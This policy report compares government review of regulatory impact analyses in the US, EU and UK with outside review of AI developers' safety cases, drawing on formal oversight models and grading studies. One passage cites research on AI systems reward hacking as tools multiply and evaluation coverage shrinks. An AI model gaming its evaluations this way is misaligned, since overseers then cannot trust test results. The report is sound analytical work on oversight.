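# What independent review of AI safety cases can learn from the oversight of regulatory impact analysis

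## How impact analyses and AI safety cases are reviewed

An impact analysis is a government's written estimate of the costs, benefits and alternatives of a proposed rule. The ministry or agency proposing the rule writes the analysis, and in most developed countries a second office, called a review body, checks it. The practice dates from the 1970s in the United States, where President Ford told agencies in 1974 to write an inflation impact statement for each major rule. In 1981 President Reagan replaced earlier, looser schemes with a "regulatory impact analysis" for rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Rulemaking*). The OECD (2021), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 92 review bodies in 39 jurisdictions as of the end of 2020, about three-quarters of which checked impact analyses.

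The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to write similar documents about their own products. A safety case gives the reasons why a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting, with evidence for each claim. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the risks its AI systems pose, and it may contain a safety case or replace one. Outsiders have started to examine some of these documents. In this report, "review board" means any third party, actual or proposed, that does so.

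Governments have decades of experience reviewing impact analyses, and AI review boards are only now starting similar work on safety cases. No published study appears to compare the two kinds of review directly, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference. The OECD also found little evidence on whether government review bodies improve regulation, partly because these bodies mostly report on procedure and seldom on results.

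### A small impact analysis

Suppose a ministry wants landlords to fit a carbon monoxide alarm in every rented home with a gas boiler. If 200,000 of these homes have no alarm, and each alarm costs £20 a year including fitting and replacement, the rule would cost landlords £4 million a year.

To estimate the benefits, the officials need a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. They expect six deaths and 200 non-fatal poisonings a year in these homes, and they assume that alarms would prevent half of each. If they value each death avoided at £2 million and each poisoning avoided at £5,000, the benefits come to £6.5 million a year, and the rule leaves society £2.5 million better off.

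They should also look at an alternative. Suppose only 80,000 of the homes have boilers more than ten years old, but these boilers cause 80% of the harm. A rule limited to those homes would cost £1.6 million and bring benefits of £5.2 million. The net gain would be £3.6 million, which is more than the original proposal's.

Much of this depends on the assumption that alarms prevent half the harm. If they prevent only a quarter, perhaps because tenants take out the batteries, the full rule loses £750,000 a year while the narrower one still gains £1 million. A minister who has already promised alarms in every home has reasons to prefer the higher figure and a document that omits the narrower option. The reviewer's job is to ask where the figure of one half came from and why the ministry considered no cheaper option.

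Real analyses follow the same pattern in more detail. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) is a memo from the then acting head of the White House office that reviews federal rules. Clark tells agencies to set out costs and benefits year by year, convert them to annual values at discount rates of 3% and 7%, and quantify the effects of alternatives where they can. For rules with effects above $1 billion, agencies must also do a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty.

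### OIRA

That White House office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. Its administrator has needed Senate confirmation since 1986. Its procedure comes from *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The full text is on the website of ASPE, a policy office in the US health department.

An agency first sends OIRA a list of its planned rules, marking those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to designate others as significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, public health or the environment. It is also significant if it may conflict with another agency's action, alter the budget of a benefit or grant programme, or raise novel legal or policy issues. Every significant rule needs some assessment of costs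 and benefits. Those with the largest economic effects need the full analysis, including feasible alternatives and the agency's reasons for rejecting them. An American version of the alarm rule would fall far below the $100 million threshold, so OIRA might never see the calculations behind it.

This filter cut the number of rules OIRA reviewed each year from between 2,000 and 3,000 under Reagan's order to between 500 and about 700 under Clinton's, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

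For some rules, review starts informally, when agency staff show early drafts to OIRA's desk officers, the analysts who handle each agency's rules. This happens most often with very large rules and rules that have a legal deadline. OIRA has defended the practice by arguing that an agency will resist changing a draft it has already cleared internally. Time spent on informal review does not count towards the official time limit, which starts later.

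The review period starts when the agency submits its complete draft. OIRA has 90 calendar days, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and the facts have not changed. It has ten working days to review preliminary notices, which come before a proposed rule. The director of the Office of Management and Budget can extend a review once, by no more than 30 days. An agency head can also ask for an extension, and the order sets no upper limit on its length.

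In October 2025, Clark set a 28-day review for deregulatory actions and a maximum of 14 days for rules that the administration considers unlawful on their face, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. He presented the change as a way to fix a slow and "ossified" process, as The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports. OIRA can therefore have less than a third as much time to review a proposal to repeal a protection as it has to review a proposal to create one.

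During the review the desk officer circulates the draft to other agencies and to White House policy offices. Clark describes what they look for: consistency with the president's priorities, compliance with statute, and sound analysis. Comments go back to the agency, the two sides negotiate, and the review ends in one of four main ways:

- OIRA clears the rule as submitted.
- OIRA clears the rule after the agency has changed it.
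- OIRA returns the rule, which means that it formally sends the draft back to the agency for reconsideration, with a written explanation.
- The agency withdraws the rule, sometimes because OIRA has encouraged it to. If the agency submits the rule again, the clock restarts.

OIRA can return a rule because its analysis is weak, because the analysis does not justify the standard chosen, because the rule conflicts with a statute or another order, or because it does not fit the president's policies. An agency could write a faultless impact analysis and still have its rule returned. OIRA both checks analysis and helps the president control agencies, and the number of returns alone does not show how many came from each role.

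OIRA has no formal power to approve or disapprove a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency decides whether to publish a rule that OIRA has returned, but agencies very rarely publish one. The order gives them good reason for caution. An agency must normally hold back a rule until OIRA finishes its review or runs out of time, and an agency head who wants to publish a returned rule can ask the president, who is also OIRA's ultimate superior, to decide. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

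Once the rule is public, the agency must identify the substantive changes made since the draft went to OIRA and say which of them OIRA suggested. OIRA must then release the documents it exchanged with the agency. It also keeps a public log of its contacts with people outside the executive branch.

For three decades, these requirements did not apply to independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump extended the requirements to these agencies with Executive Order 14215, published in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts monetary policy from OIRA review.

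### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts most EU legislation, and its departments write the accompanying impact analyses. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which is part of the Commission, checks drafts of these analyses. The Commission appoints the Board's nine members: a chair with the rank of director-general, four senior officials and four outside experts. They work full-time for a single three-year term, which the Commission can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances, according to its description of the Board. Members may not take instructions from anyone. However, the Commission's Secretariat-General provides the Board's secretariat, and the chair needs the Commission president's agreement to amend the Board's rules.

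The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2023) let a department ask for an early "upstream" meeting while its plans are firm enough to discuss but still open to change. Board members speak at this meeting in a personal capacity, and their advice does not bind the Board. For the formal review, the department gives three months' notice of the meeting date it wants and submits its draft at least four weeks before the meeting. The Board sends a checklist of its main concerns at least two working days before the meeting and its written opinion within three working days afterwards. Members try to reach consensus and, if they cannot, vote by simple majority.

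The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. A proposal can proceed with either kind of positive opinion. After a negative one, the department must revise its analysis and resubmit it. The Board's second opinion is usually its last. If that is also negative, only the Commission's vice-president for interinstitutional relations and foresight can put the proposal to the full College of Commissioners, which then decides whether to go ahead. The Board therefore cannot stop a proposal that the commissioners are determined to adopt. It has even less power over evaluations of existing laws, which a department may publish despite a negative opinion.

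The Board's opinion accompanies the draft through the Commission's internal decision-making. The public sees the opinion only after the Commission has adopted the proposal, which is too late for the public to influence the Commission's choice but early enough for the Parliament and the member states to use the opinion.

An April 2026 reform narrows the Board's role. Major new initiatives and substantial revisions still need a full analysis and an opinion. "Targeted initiatives", which adjust a law without significantly altering its objectives, need only a lighter analysis and a recommendation from the Board. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the European Commission itself decides how to classify each proposal. The Commission plans to gradually add the changes to its guidelines. Its plans were still under debate in late September, when members of an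 EU advisory body asked for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards, according to the EESC's *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

### The Regulatory Policy Committee

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee is more separate from the officials whose work it checks. Its members are economists and generalists from business and academia who are appointed through open competition under the government's code for public appointments, according to the committee's *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*.

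In its guide to its ratings, the Regulatory Policy Committee explains that it comments on how well a department has made its case and assessed the likely effects, not on whether the rule is a good idea. With the alarm rule, it would ask what evidence supports the claim that alarms prevent half the harm, and leave ministers to decide whether landlords should pay for their tenants' safety.

Since September 2023, departments have had to produce an options assessment, which compares possible solutions at an early stage. A final impact analysis follows for rules with a significant impact. The committee formally rates the rationale for acting, the identification of options (including the effect on small businesses), and the justification for the preferred option. A failure on any of these produces a red rating, "not fit for purpose". Otherwise the rating is green, though it may come with many suggestions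 for improvement.

Other parts of the document, including the scorecard of expected impacts and the plan for monitoring the rule once it is in force, get grades from "good" to "very weak" that don't affect the formal rating. If the ministry left the narrower alarm rule out of its document, it would risk a red rating. An optimistic figure in the scorecard might lead to nothing worse than a "weak" grade, unless the error also undermined the case for the preferred option. Readers of a green rating need to know which parts of the analysis it covers.

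If a department's first submission has serious faults, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) can privately send the department an initial review notice, giving it a chance to repair the analysis before the committee rates it in a formal opinion. The RPC mentions these notices in an undated guide to its process. *RPC opinion impact of Financial Services and Markets Bill* describes a case in which the department received a notice and sent back a revised submission, which also contained a measure missing from the original. The committee's newer guide to its ratings does not mention the notices, so their role under the 2023 framework is less certain.

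The committee's workload is much smaller than OIRA's. In 2024–25 it received 77 submissions: 43 impact analyses under the old framework, 27 submissions under the new one and seven reviews of rules already in force (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025*, 2025).

The Regulatory Policy Committee's opinions advise ministers and inform Parliament, but they carry no veto. They also depend on departments submitting their analyses on time. The committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) describes a case in which the business department submitted its analysis late. The committee sent its opinion to the department on 8 December 2025, the department published the analysis on 22 January 2026, and the committee published its opinion five days later.

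### Safety cases

Safety cases come from engineering. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries began to doubt the older method of checking a design against fixed rules, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its plant might fail. A safety case makes the developer responsible for working this out. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they presume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

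The simplest kind is an inability argument: the model cannot do X, so it cannot cause harm Y. Suppose a developer wants to offer a chat model to anyone with a free account. It adopts an objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, under which the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. For the danger of biological weapons, the argument might run as follows:

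1. A person without training could cause such an event with the model's help only if the model could guide them through making a dangerous pathogen.
2. The model cannot do this.
3. If the model had the ability, the developer's tests would have revealed it.
4. The model will not gain the ability during the period that the safety case covers.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Outside experts can advise on which abilities would be dangerous. Test results and reports from external testers can support the claim that the model lacks them. For the claim about the future, the developer can forecast how much better prompting, added software tools and further training might improve the model, and leave a margin. In the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the margin includes a year of expected improvement from prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new safety case once the model has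 used it up. A complete case would do the same for cyberattacks and every other route to mass harm.

The claim about the tests is the hardest to check from outside. A reviewer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions and too little time.

An inability argument also stops working once a model has the dangerous ability. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for such systems. Critics in older industries also argue that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

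In the process they describe, the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. The safety case then goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board of directors or a regulator. In some industries, the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

Many developers also have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds are wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the safety case to justify the framework as well as document compliance with it. A risk report may omit that justification. A review board that receives only a list of tests and safeguards would first have to work out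 what argument they are meant to support.

### The four reviews compared

The last column of the table follows the process that Buhl and colleagues describe. Actual arrangements vary.

| | OIRA | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Regulatory Policy Committee | Outside review of an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Federal agency | Commission department | Government department | AI developer |
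| Reviewer | White House staff | Five Commission officials and four outside experts | Outside experts | Auditor, expert panel or regulator |
| Who appoints the reviewer | The president, with Senate confirmation, for the administrator | The Commission | Government, after open competition | The developer, if the review is voluntary |
| Power over the decision | Can return a rule; the president settles disputes | Can force a rewrite; commissioners can proceed after two negative opinions | Advice only | Usually advice, unless the reviewer is a regulator |
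| Timing | Before the proposed rule and again before the final rule; normally up to 90 days | Before the Commission adopts a proposal; opinion within three working days of the meeting | At the options stage and, for larger rules, the final stage | Before a major decision such as release |
| Publication | Changes and documents after the rule appears | Opinion after the Commission adopts the proposal | Opinion, for ministers and Parliament | Depends on the contract or the law |

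Impact analyses and AI safety cases are written by organizations that want the project to go ahead. An agency that submits a rule to OIRA has usually spent months or years on it, and its leaders may have promised it in public. An AI developer with a finished model has customers waiting and competitors close behind. Either can bias the document without lying, because it picks the baseline or the test, decides which alternatives or dangers to include, and knows far more about the weak points than the reviewer does.

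The problem can be worse when the reviewer is not independent of those it reviews. OIRA answers to the president, and many of the rules it reviews carry out the president's programme. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board sits inside the institution whose drafts it grades. A developer that hires its own review board would presumably have more power over its reviewer than a British department has over the Regulatory Policy Committee, since it could choose the members, decide what they see and decline to hire them again. Such a board would need to ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the dangerous ability, much as a reviewer of the alarm rule would ask who decided that alarms prevent half the harm.

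## What formal models of oversight predict

Political economists have used small mathematical models to study what happens when a reviewer cannot see how much effort an author has made. In these models, each side does what is best for itself, given what it expects the other to do. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) presents the model that fits OIRA most closely.

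### An overseer with only a veto

The model has two players, an agency and an overseer, which could be a court or OIRA. The agency moves first, deciding whether to propose a rule and how much effort to put into it. The overseer can see some of this effort, such as a detailed cost-benefit calculation, but not all of it. The hidden part might include informal talks with industry or careful thought about effects that are hard to quantify. After looking at the visible effort, the overseer lets the rule through or blocks it. It cannot rewrite the rule, cut the agency's budget or measure the rule's quality directly. OIRA has no formal veto, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson treat it as having one because in practice it can delay a rule indefinitely.

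The agency and the overseer both prefer better rules, but they disagree about how good a rule must be to beat having no new rule. In the cases that matter, the overseer requires higher quality. The quality of a rule is f(*v*, *h*), where *v* is the agency's visible effort and *h* is its hidden effort. If the rule goes through, the agency's payoff is f(*v*, *h*) − c(*v* + *h*), where c is the cost of effort, which only the agency bears. Each extra unit of effort adds less quality and costs more than the one before.

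The agency therefore adds hidden effort until the burden of one more unit would equal its benefit. If the overseer demands more visible effort, every further unit becomes more burdensome, so the agency stops sooner and hidden effort falls. Because the overseer knows this, it can work out from the visible effort how much hidden effort the agency made, and it blocks the rule if the total is too low.

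In this model, review changes nothing if the agency's own choice already satisfies the overseer. Otherwise, the agency either raises its visible effort to the lowest level the overseer will accept or gives up the rule. It never submits a rule it expects the overseer to reject, so the overseer never blocks anything, however much influence it has.

When the agency does raise its visible effort, the rule gets better, because the overseer would otherwise have blocked it. But the agency puts too much of its effort into work the overseer can see, and the same total effort, divided differently, would have produced a better rule.

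### A worked example

In this illustration with invented numbers, officials preparing the carbon monoxide alarm rule divide their weeks between building the cost tables and finding out whether tenants leave the batteries in. The work on the tables is visible, and the work on the batteries is hidden. The quality of the analysis is the square root of the weeks of visible work plus the square root of the weeks of hidden work.

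| | Visible weeks | Hidden weeks | Total | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials choose freely | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Reviewer demands 8 visible weeks; budget stays at 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4.24 |
| Reviewer demands 8 visible weeks; officials spend 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4.83 |
| Officials spend 12 weeks, split evenly | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4.90 |

The reviewer's demand makes the analysis worse if the officials have only ten weeks and better if they respond by spending twelve. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, only the improvement can happen. A reviewer that foresaw quality falling to 4.24 would have no reason to insist on eight weeks of visible work, because the result would be a worse rule. Quality falls only if the reviewer misjudges how much time the officials have, or applies a checklist without considering what other work the officials will drop to meet it.

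Even the improvement is wasteful. Officials could have reached 4.83 with about 11.7 weeks, split evenly.

That waste can lead a ministry to abandon a rule. Suppose the ministry's payoff is the rule's quality minus (0.0916*t* + 0.0066*t*²), where *t* is the total weeks of work. If nobody reviews the rule, the ministry's best choice is five and five, which gives it a payoff of 2.90. Its best response to the reviewer's demand is eight and four, which gives it 2.78. A ministry that values having no rule at 2.80 will drop the alarm rule rather than meet the demand. If the reviewer could see all of the work, the ministry could split 11.7 weeks evenly. The reviewer would get the same quality as under the demand, the ministry's payoff would be 2.86, and the rule would go ahead.

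For this reason, agencies in the model gain nothing by hiding their work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose more would do little good, and that reformers should increase the overseer's expertise or make disclosure less burdensome.

Whether society gains from oversight depends on what is wrong with the agency. Some agencies share the public's aims but work too little, which Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson call slack. The public then does best with an overseer more sceptical of new rules than the public itself, but not so sceptical that the agency gives up. Other agencies work hard for aims the public does not share, which Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson call drift. If the agency's effort also burdens society, for instance by taking staff from other useful work, an overseer that makes the agency work harder leaves society worse off than no rule at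 all, because the rule is only just good enough for the overseer to accept and society still has to bear the extra work. Either leaving the agency alone or banning the rule would do at least as well.

### How high to set the standard of evidence

Matthew Stephenson, the law professor who co-wrote that model, has also asked how much evidence an overseer should demand. In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), an official decides whether to continue her research by comparing what she can expect if she stops now with what she can expect if she goes on. A higher standard of evidence makes stopping less attractive, because she will not get the rule she wants if her evidence is weak. An agency that hopes to require a new safety technology in cars will study it more rigorously if the law demands "clear and convincing" evidence rather than only "substantial" evidence.

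Past some point, a higher standard leads the agency to do no research, because it expects to fail however much it does. Stephenson cites a history by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst suggesting that something like this happened in American car safety. As the courts demanded increasingly rigorous evidence for design standards, the Department of Transportation abandoned those standards and turned to recalling models after they had proved unsafe. A higher standard also doesn't encourage research by an official who prefers the status quo and can keep it by doing nothing.

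Stephenson gives a numerical example of a second problem, in which an author chooses the cheaper study over the more useful one. For an agency considering a pollution rule, a study of the environmental benefits would cost 12 and improve its decision by 12.5 on average. A study of the economic costs would cost 4 and improve the decision by 5. Doing both would cost 16 and improve it by 15. Left alone, the agency studies only the economic costs, for a net gain of 1. The legislature does not pay for the research, so it would much prefer the study of benefits. It can get that study by forbidding the agency to consider economic costs, even though this means ignoring relevant facts.

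An overseer can also encourage research by being lenient about the results. *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (Stephenson 2008) shows that an agency has more reason to investigate if it is allowed to go ahead even after finding evidence against its proposal. In an extension of the model, the court requires a certain amount of research, whatever the findings. Both approaches can lead to worse decisions once the evidence is in.

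These schemes mostly need an overseer that can set its standard in advance and keep to it. The overseer in the 2007 model cannot do this, because once an agency submits a rule that is better than no rule, the overseer has no reason to carry out a threat to block it. It therefore cannot push the agency to do more than barely meet that standard.

### What changes when the author is an AI developer

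None of the oversight models above is about AI developers, so applying them to safety cases is an inference. The closest match to the cost tables is the number of evaluations in a risk report, which anyone can count. The hidden work is the effort testers put into drawing out an AI model's full ability, by improving the instructions, adding software tools or giving the model extra training. A review board that asks for more evaluations may get a longer report with less effort behind each one.

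Counting evaluations may become less informative as AI systems gain tools. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson build on this result, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI systems, though not to the companies that build them. The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, the share of a system's behaviour covered by evaluation falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, because the possible combinations of tools multiply faster than evaluators can test them.

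A developer racing its rivals may also have little spare time. In the 2007 model, the faster the cost of extra effort rises, the more hidden effort the agency gives up for each extra unit of visible effort. If the release date and testing team are fixed, the developer gives up almost one unit of hidden effort for each visible unit it adds, and the outcome is close to the 4.24 in the table. A new board could easily make a demand that has this effect if it does not know how many staff the developer has or how much careful testing can reveal, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson assume that the overseer knows both the value and the cost of effort.

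The most important assumption in these models is that the author wants quality for its own sake. A developer has some reasons to want a safe model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), AI providers face no liability or direct loss of reputation when accidents happen, but they still have a reason to invest in safety because their business customers bear the costs of accidents and will pay for a safer model. That incentive would presumably be weaker for harm to people who are not customers. Careful testing can also reveal a dangerous ability and delay the release, whereas working harder never hurts an agency in this way in the 2007 model.

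Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, drop the assumption. In their model, a firm knows roughly how effective its product is and earns revenue only if a regulator approves it. The regulator announces a statistical threshold in advance, and the firm decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run. If the product is worse than those already on the market, a firm that applies runs the smallest trial allowed, because a larger one would be more likely to show that the product is worse. A stricter threshold keeps out more bad products but also deters some good ones, especially those with low revenue compared with the cost of a trial. A leading AI model can earn so much that a strict standard would probably not deter its developer from applying. The greater worry is that a developer with doubts about its model will test it as little as the board permits.

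This also undermines the advice against compulsory disclosure. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that agencies' willingness to disclose depends on both sides wanting quality. A developer that mainly wants approval has reasons to hide weak testing, so a board may need a right to see the test records. A long, expensive report doesn't provide much reassurance either. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) considers judges who cannot assess a policy and assess the agency's explanation instead. In this theory, an agency's willingness to pay for a thorough explanation shows that it values the policy. A developer's willingness to pay for a thorough risk report may show only how much it expects to earn from the release.

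The basic model assumes that visible and hidden effort are separate, so that more of one does not make the other more or less useful. In AI testing, each probably makes the other more useful. Better tools for the AI model improve the results of every evaluation that uses them, so a developer with 50 evaluations to run gains more from building those tools than a developer with five. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that if this effect is strong enough, demanding visible work increases hidden work too. This would help the board only if the developer wants accurate results.

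If a board can only advise, and the developer loses nothing by ignoring it, the formal model implies that the developer will test exactly as it would have without the board. Even a board with a veto can't preserve the status quo as OIRA does when it blocks a rule and the old rules stay in force. Competitors may release similar AI models a month after the board blocks one, so blocking it does less good and the developer loses more by giving up.

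Whose work the board reviews also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety requirement for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can cut its own spending on safety and rely on the specialists to reach the minimum. This happens in two of the three markets in the paper's numerical example, and adding a requirement for the developer prevents it. The regulator in the model can measure safety directly, which an AI review board cannot yet do.

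A model can show that an outcome follows from its assumptions, but not how large the effect is or whether the assumptions hold. The alarm example uses square roots because they make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the equivalent curve for AI testing. Finding out whether review improves real impact analyses, and how often agencies avoid review, requires data.

The models suggest that a review board should spend less effort counting evaluations and more finding out how the developer carried them out. The board could choose a few important tests without warning, have its own experts repeat them with more time and better tools, and compare their scores with the developer's. A large gap would show that the developer had not tried hard enough, and a developer that expected the check would have a reason to try harder.

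## Grading studies of whether review improves analysis

To test whether review improves impact analyses, researchers need a way to judge the quality of an analysis. Review bodies publish ratings, but a rise in their pass rate could mean that departments are doing better work or that reviewers have become more lenient. Academic researchers have therefore graded published analyses themselves against fixed criteria and looked for patterns, such as whether analyses score higher when OIRA has spent longer reviewing them.

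### Yes-or-no checklists

The simplest way to grade an analysis is to record whether it contains certain items. *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (Hahn and Dudley 2007) did this for 74 analyses of environmental rules from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations, checking, for example, whether the agency had estimated the costs, put a monetary value on the benefits and considered alternatives. Many analyses lacked some of this basic information, and Hahn and Dudley found no consistent difference between administrations.

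*Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) compares the results of several checklist studies, including Ellig's own. In these studies, 90–100% of analyses gave a monetary figure for at least some costs, but only 50–76% did so for benefits. About 70–80% discussed alternatives.

A checklist is quick to use, and two graders will usually agree on the answers, but a weak analysis can score well. The alarm rule would get a tick for benefits because the ministry valued them at £6.5 million, even if an official had invented the assumption that alarms prevent half the harm. It would get another tick for alternatives if the ministry had mentioned one that nobody would choose.

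### The Regulatory Report Card

In 2009 the Mercatus Center at George Mason University began a more demanding scheme called the Regulatory Report Card. Its graders covered all 130 rules proposed between 2008 and 2013 that were significant enough to need a full impact analysis, required or banned something, and had cleared OIRA review. These were less than 1% of the 14,795 rules proposed in those years. The graders also looked at 40 rules that carry out federal spending or tax programmes, but stopped when it became clear that most of those analyses were far worse.

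The main score covers four questions:

- How well does the agency show that a problem exists, and what causes it?
- How well does it assess a broad range of alternatives?
- How well does it show that the rule will bring the promised benefits?
- How well does it assess the costs?

Each question earns between 0 and 5 points. An analysis gets 0 if it has almost nothing relevant, 3 if it covers some aspects reasonably thoroughly, and 5 if it covers nearly all of them and includes at least one practice worth copying. Two trained graders read each proposed rule and its analysis, scored a series of narrower questions and averaged the results. More than 20 people graded in changing pairs over the years, and tests showed good consistency in their scoring. They separately scored how well the agency explained its use of the analysis.

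The 130 analyses averaged 10.7 out of 20, with scores ranging from 2 to 18. Agencies scored highest on benefits, averaging 3.2 out of 5, and lowest on the underlying problem, averaging 2.2. Only 17 analyses had reasonably thorough evidence for what the agency said was causing the problem. For 77 rules, the agency did not explain how any part of the analysis had affected its decisions.

This closer reading gives some different results from the checklists. Checklist studies found that 70–80% of analyses described a market failure or other problem, but the Report Card graders judged that only 42% did so reasonably thoroughly. The checklists also made agencies look better at analysing costs than benefits, because more analyses put a monetary figure on costs, whereas the Report Card scores suggest that agencies are better at benefits. Most agencies counted what businesses would spend to comply,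 but only 15 analyses looked properly at the costs that arise when people change their behaviour in response to a rule.

OIRA had already reviewed all 130 analyses. Ellig concludes that there are limits to what OIRA's review can achieve, which seems fair, although the drafts that agencies first sent to OIRA may have been much worse.

The Mercatus Center started the project and its researchers ran it. The centre favours free markets and has long received money from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch, a critic of much federal regulation. During the project, its scholars also sent agencies many comments on how to improve the analyses the graders were scoring. There are still some reasons to trust the scores. The criteria come from White House guidance to agencies, and the graders published notes explaining each score. Environmental rules, a common target for opponents of regulation,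 scored slightly better than other rules once Ellig controlled for other factors.

Any bias is more likely to be in the graders' idea of good analysis. For example, analyses of energy-efficiency standards for appliances averaged 1.6 out of 5 for their treatment of the underlying problem. The Department of Energy had assumed that buyers undervalue future savings on their bills, and the graders wanted evidence. Economists disagree about how common this mistake is, and a grader who thought it was obviously common might have asked for less evidence.

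### Whether longer reviews go with better scores

Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, used these scores to look for signs that review works. For the 71 rules that cleared OIRA between 2008 and 2010, they used a score out of 40, which added four criteria on how easy each analysis was to find, check and read. The average was 24.15, with a standard deviation of 4.66.

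They measured OIRA's effort by the number of days it spent on each rule, which averaged 62. They measured its political influence by whether it had a Senate-confirmed head or a career official filling in. To measure the agencies' effort, they and their assistants searched the documents for five activities, such as asking the public for information before proposing the rule. They then estimated how the score varied with each of these factors, holding the others constant and controlling for the department, the size of the rule's effects, the number of public comments and the timing of elections.

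The table gives results from two of their four methods. The three-stage method is meant to address the possibility that better analysis leads agencies to consult more, rather than consultation improving the analysis.

| Factor | Number of rules (of 71) | Difference in score out of 40, ordinary regression | Difference in score out of 40, three-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency had issued an earlier notice or request for information | 34 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
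| Agency consulted state, local or tribal governments | 12 | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| Agency consulted an advisory committee | 32 | +1.6 (weak evidence) | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Agency held a public meeting before the proposal | 23 | −4.2 | −4.8 |
| Agency promised a public meeting after the proposal | 21 | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |
| OIRA had an acting head | 10 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
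| OIRA review lasted 62 days, compared with none | | +3.4 | +4.0 |

The figure for review time comes from a curve. In the ordinary regression, a review of *t* days goes with a score 0.08*t* − 0.0004*t*² points higher. The gain is 1.9 points at 28 days and 3.4 points at 62 days, peaks at 4.0 points at 100 days and then shrinks. If the link were causal, cutting an average review from 62 days to the 28 that OIRA now allows for deregulatory actions would lower its score by about 1.5 points out of 40. But the estimate is imprecise. Its t-statistic in this regression is 1.47, below the 1.65 or so that researchers normally require for even weak significance, though the other three methods give stronger results.

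Longer review may not cause the higher scores. Ellig and Fike accept that OIRA may simply need more time to read a thorough analysis. To rule this out, they needed a factor that lengthens reviews without affecting quality in any other way, and they found no convincing one. A long review can also mean that OIRA and the agency are arguing about the rule itself. When Ellig and Fike left out reviews longer than 90 days, and then those longer than 120, the results hardly changed. This excludes the worst disputes but keeps any that the two sides settled within the normal time.

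The evidence on what agencies do before the proposal is somewhat stronger. In the three-stage method, Ellig and Fike predicted each activity from factors such as the rule's subject and legal deadlines, and they found no sign that agencies with better analyses consulted more. They also describe how an early notice can help. Before the Department of Energy sets an efficiency standard, it publishes a preliminary analysis without proposing a particular standard and gives the public 75 days to comment. When it did this for refrigerators, manufacturers pointed out that efficient models have more parts that can break, and the department added repair costs to its estimates. Other comments led it to replace guesses based on household surveys with readings from electricity meters. An AI developer could similarly show a review board its plan for testing a model before running the tests, while the plan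 is still easy to change.

Public meetings were associated with lower scores. Ellig and Fike suggest that when agencies hold these meetings, they may rely on deals between interest groups instead of analysis, or may write less down because the main groups have already heard the discussion.

All these estimates come from a small sample. The ordinary regression has 30 explanatory variables for 71 rules, and all ten rules reviewed under an acting head date from a single period in 2009. An earlier paper with the same title, Ellig and Fike (2013), found that advisory committees did not seem to help and might do harm. The finding about acting heads is better supported. Ellig's later study of all 130 rules includes a second period under an acting head, in 2012 and 2013, and analyses reviewed under an acting head averaged 9.5 out of 20, compared with 10.9 for the rest.

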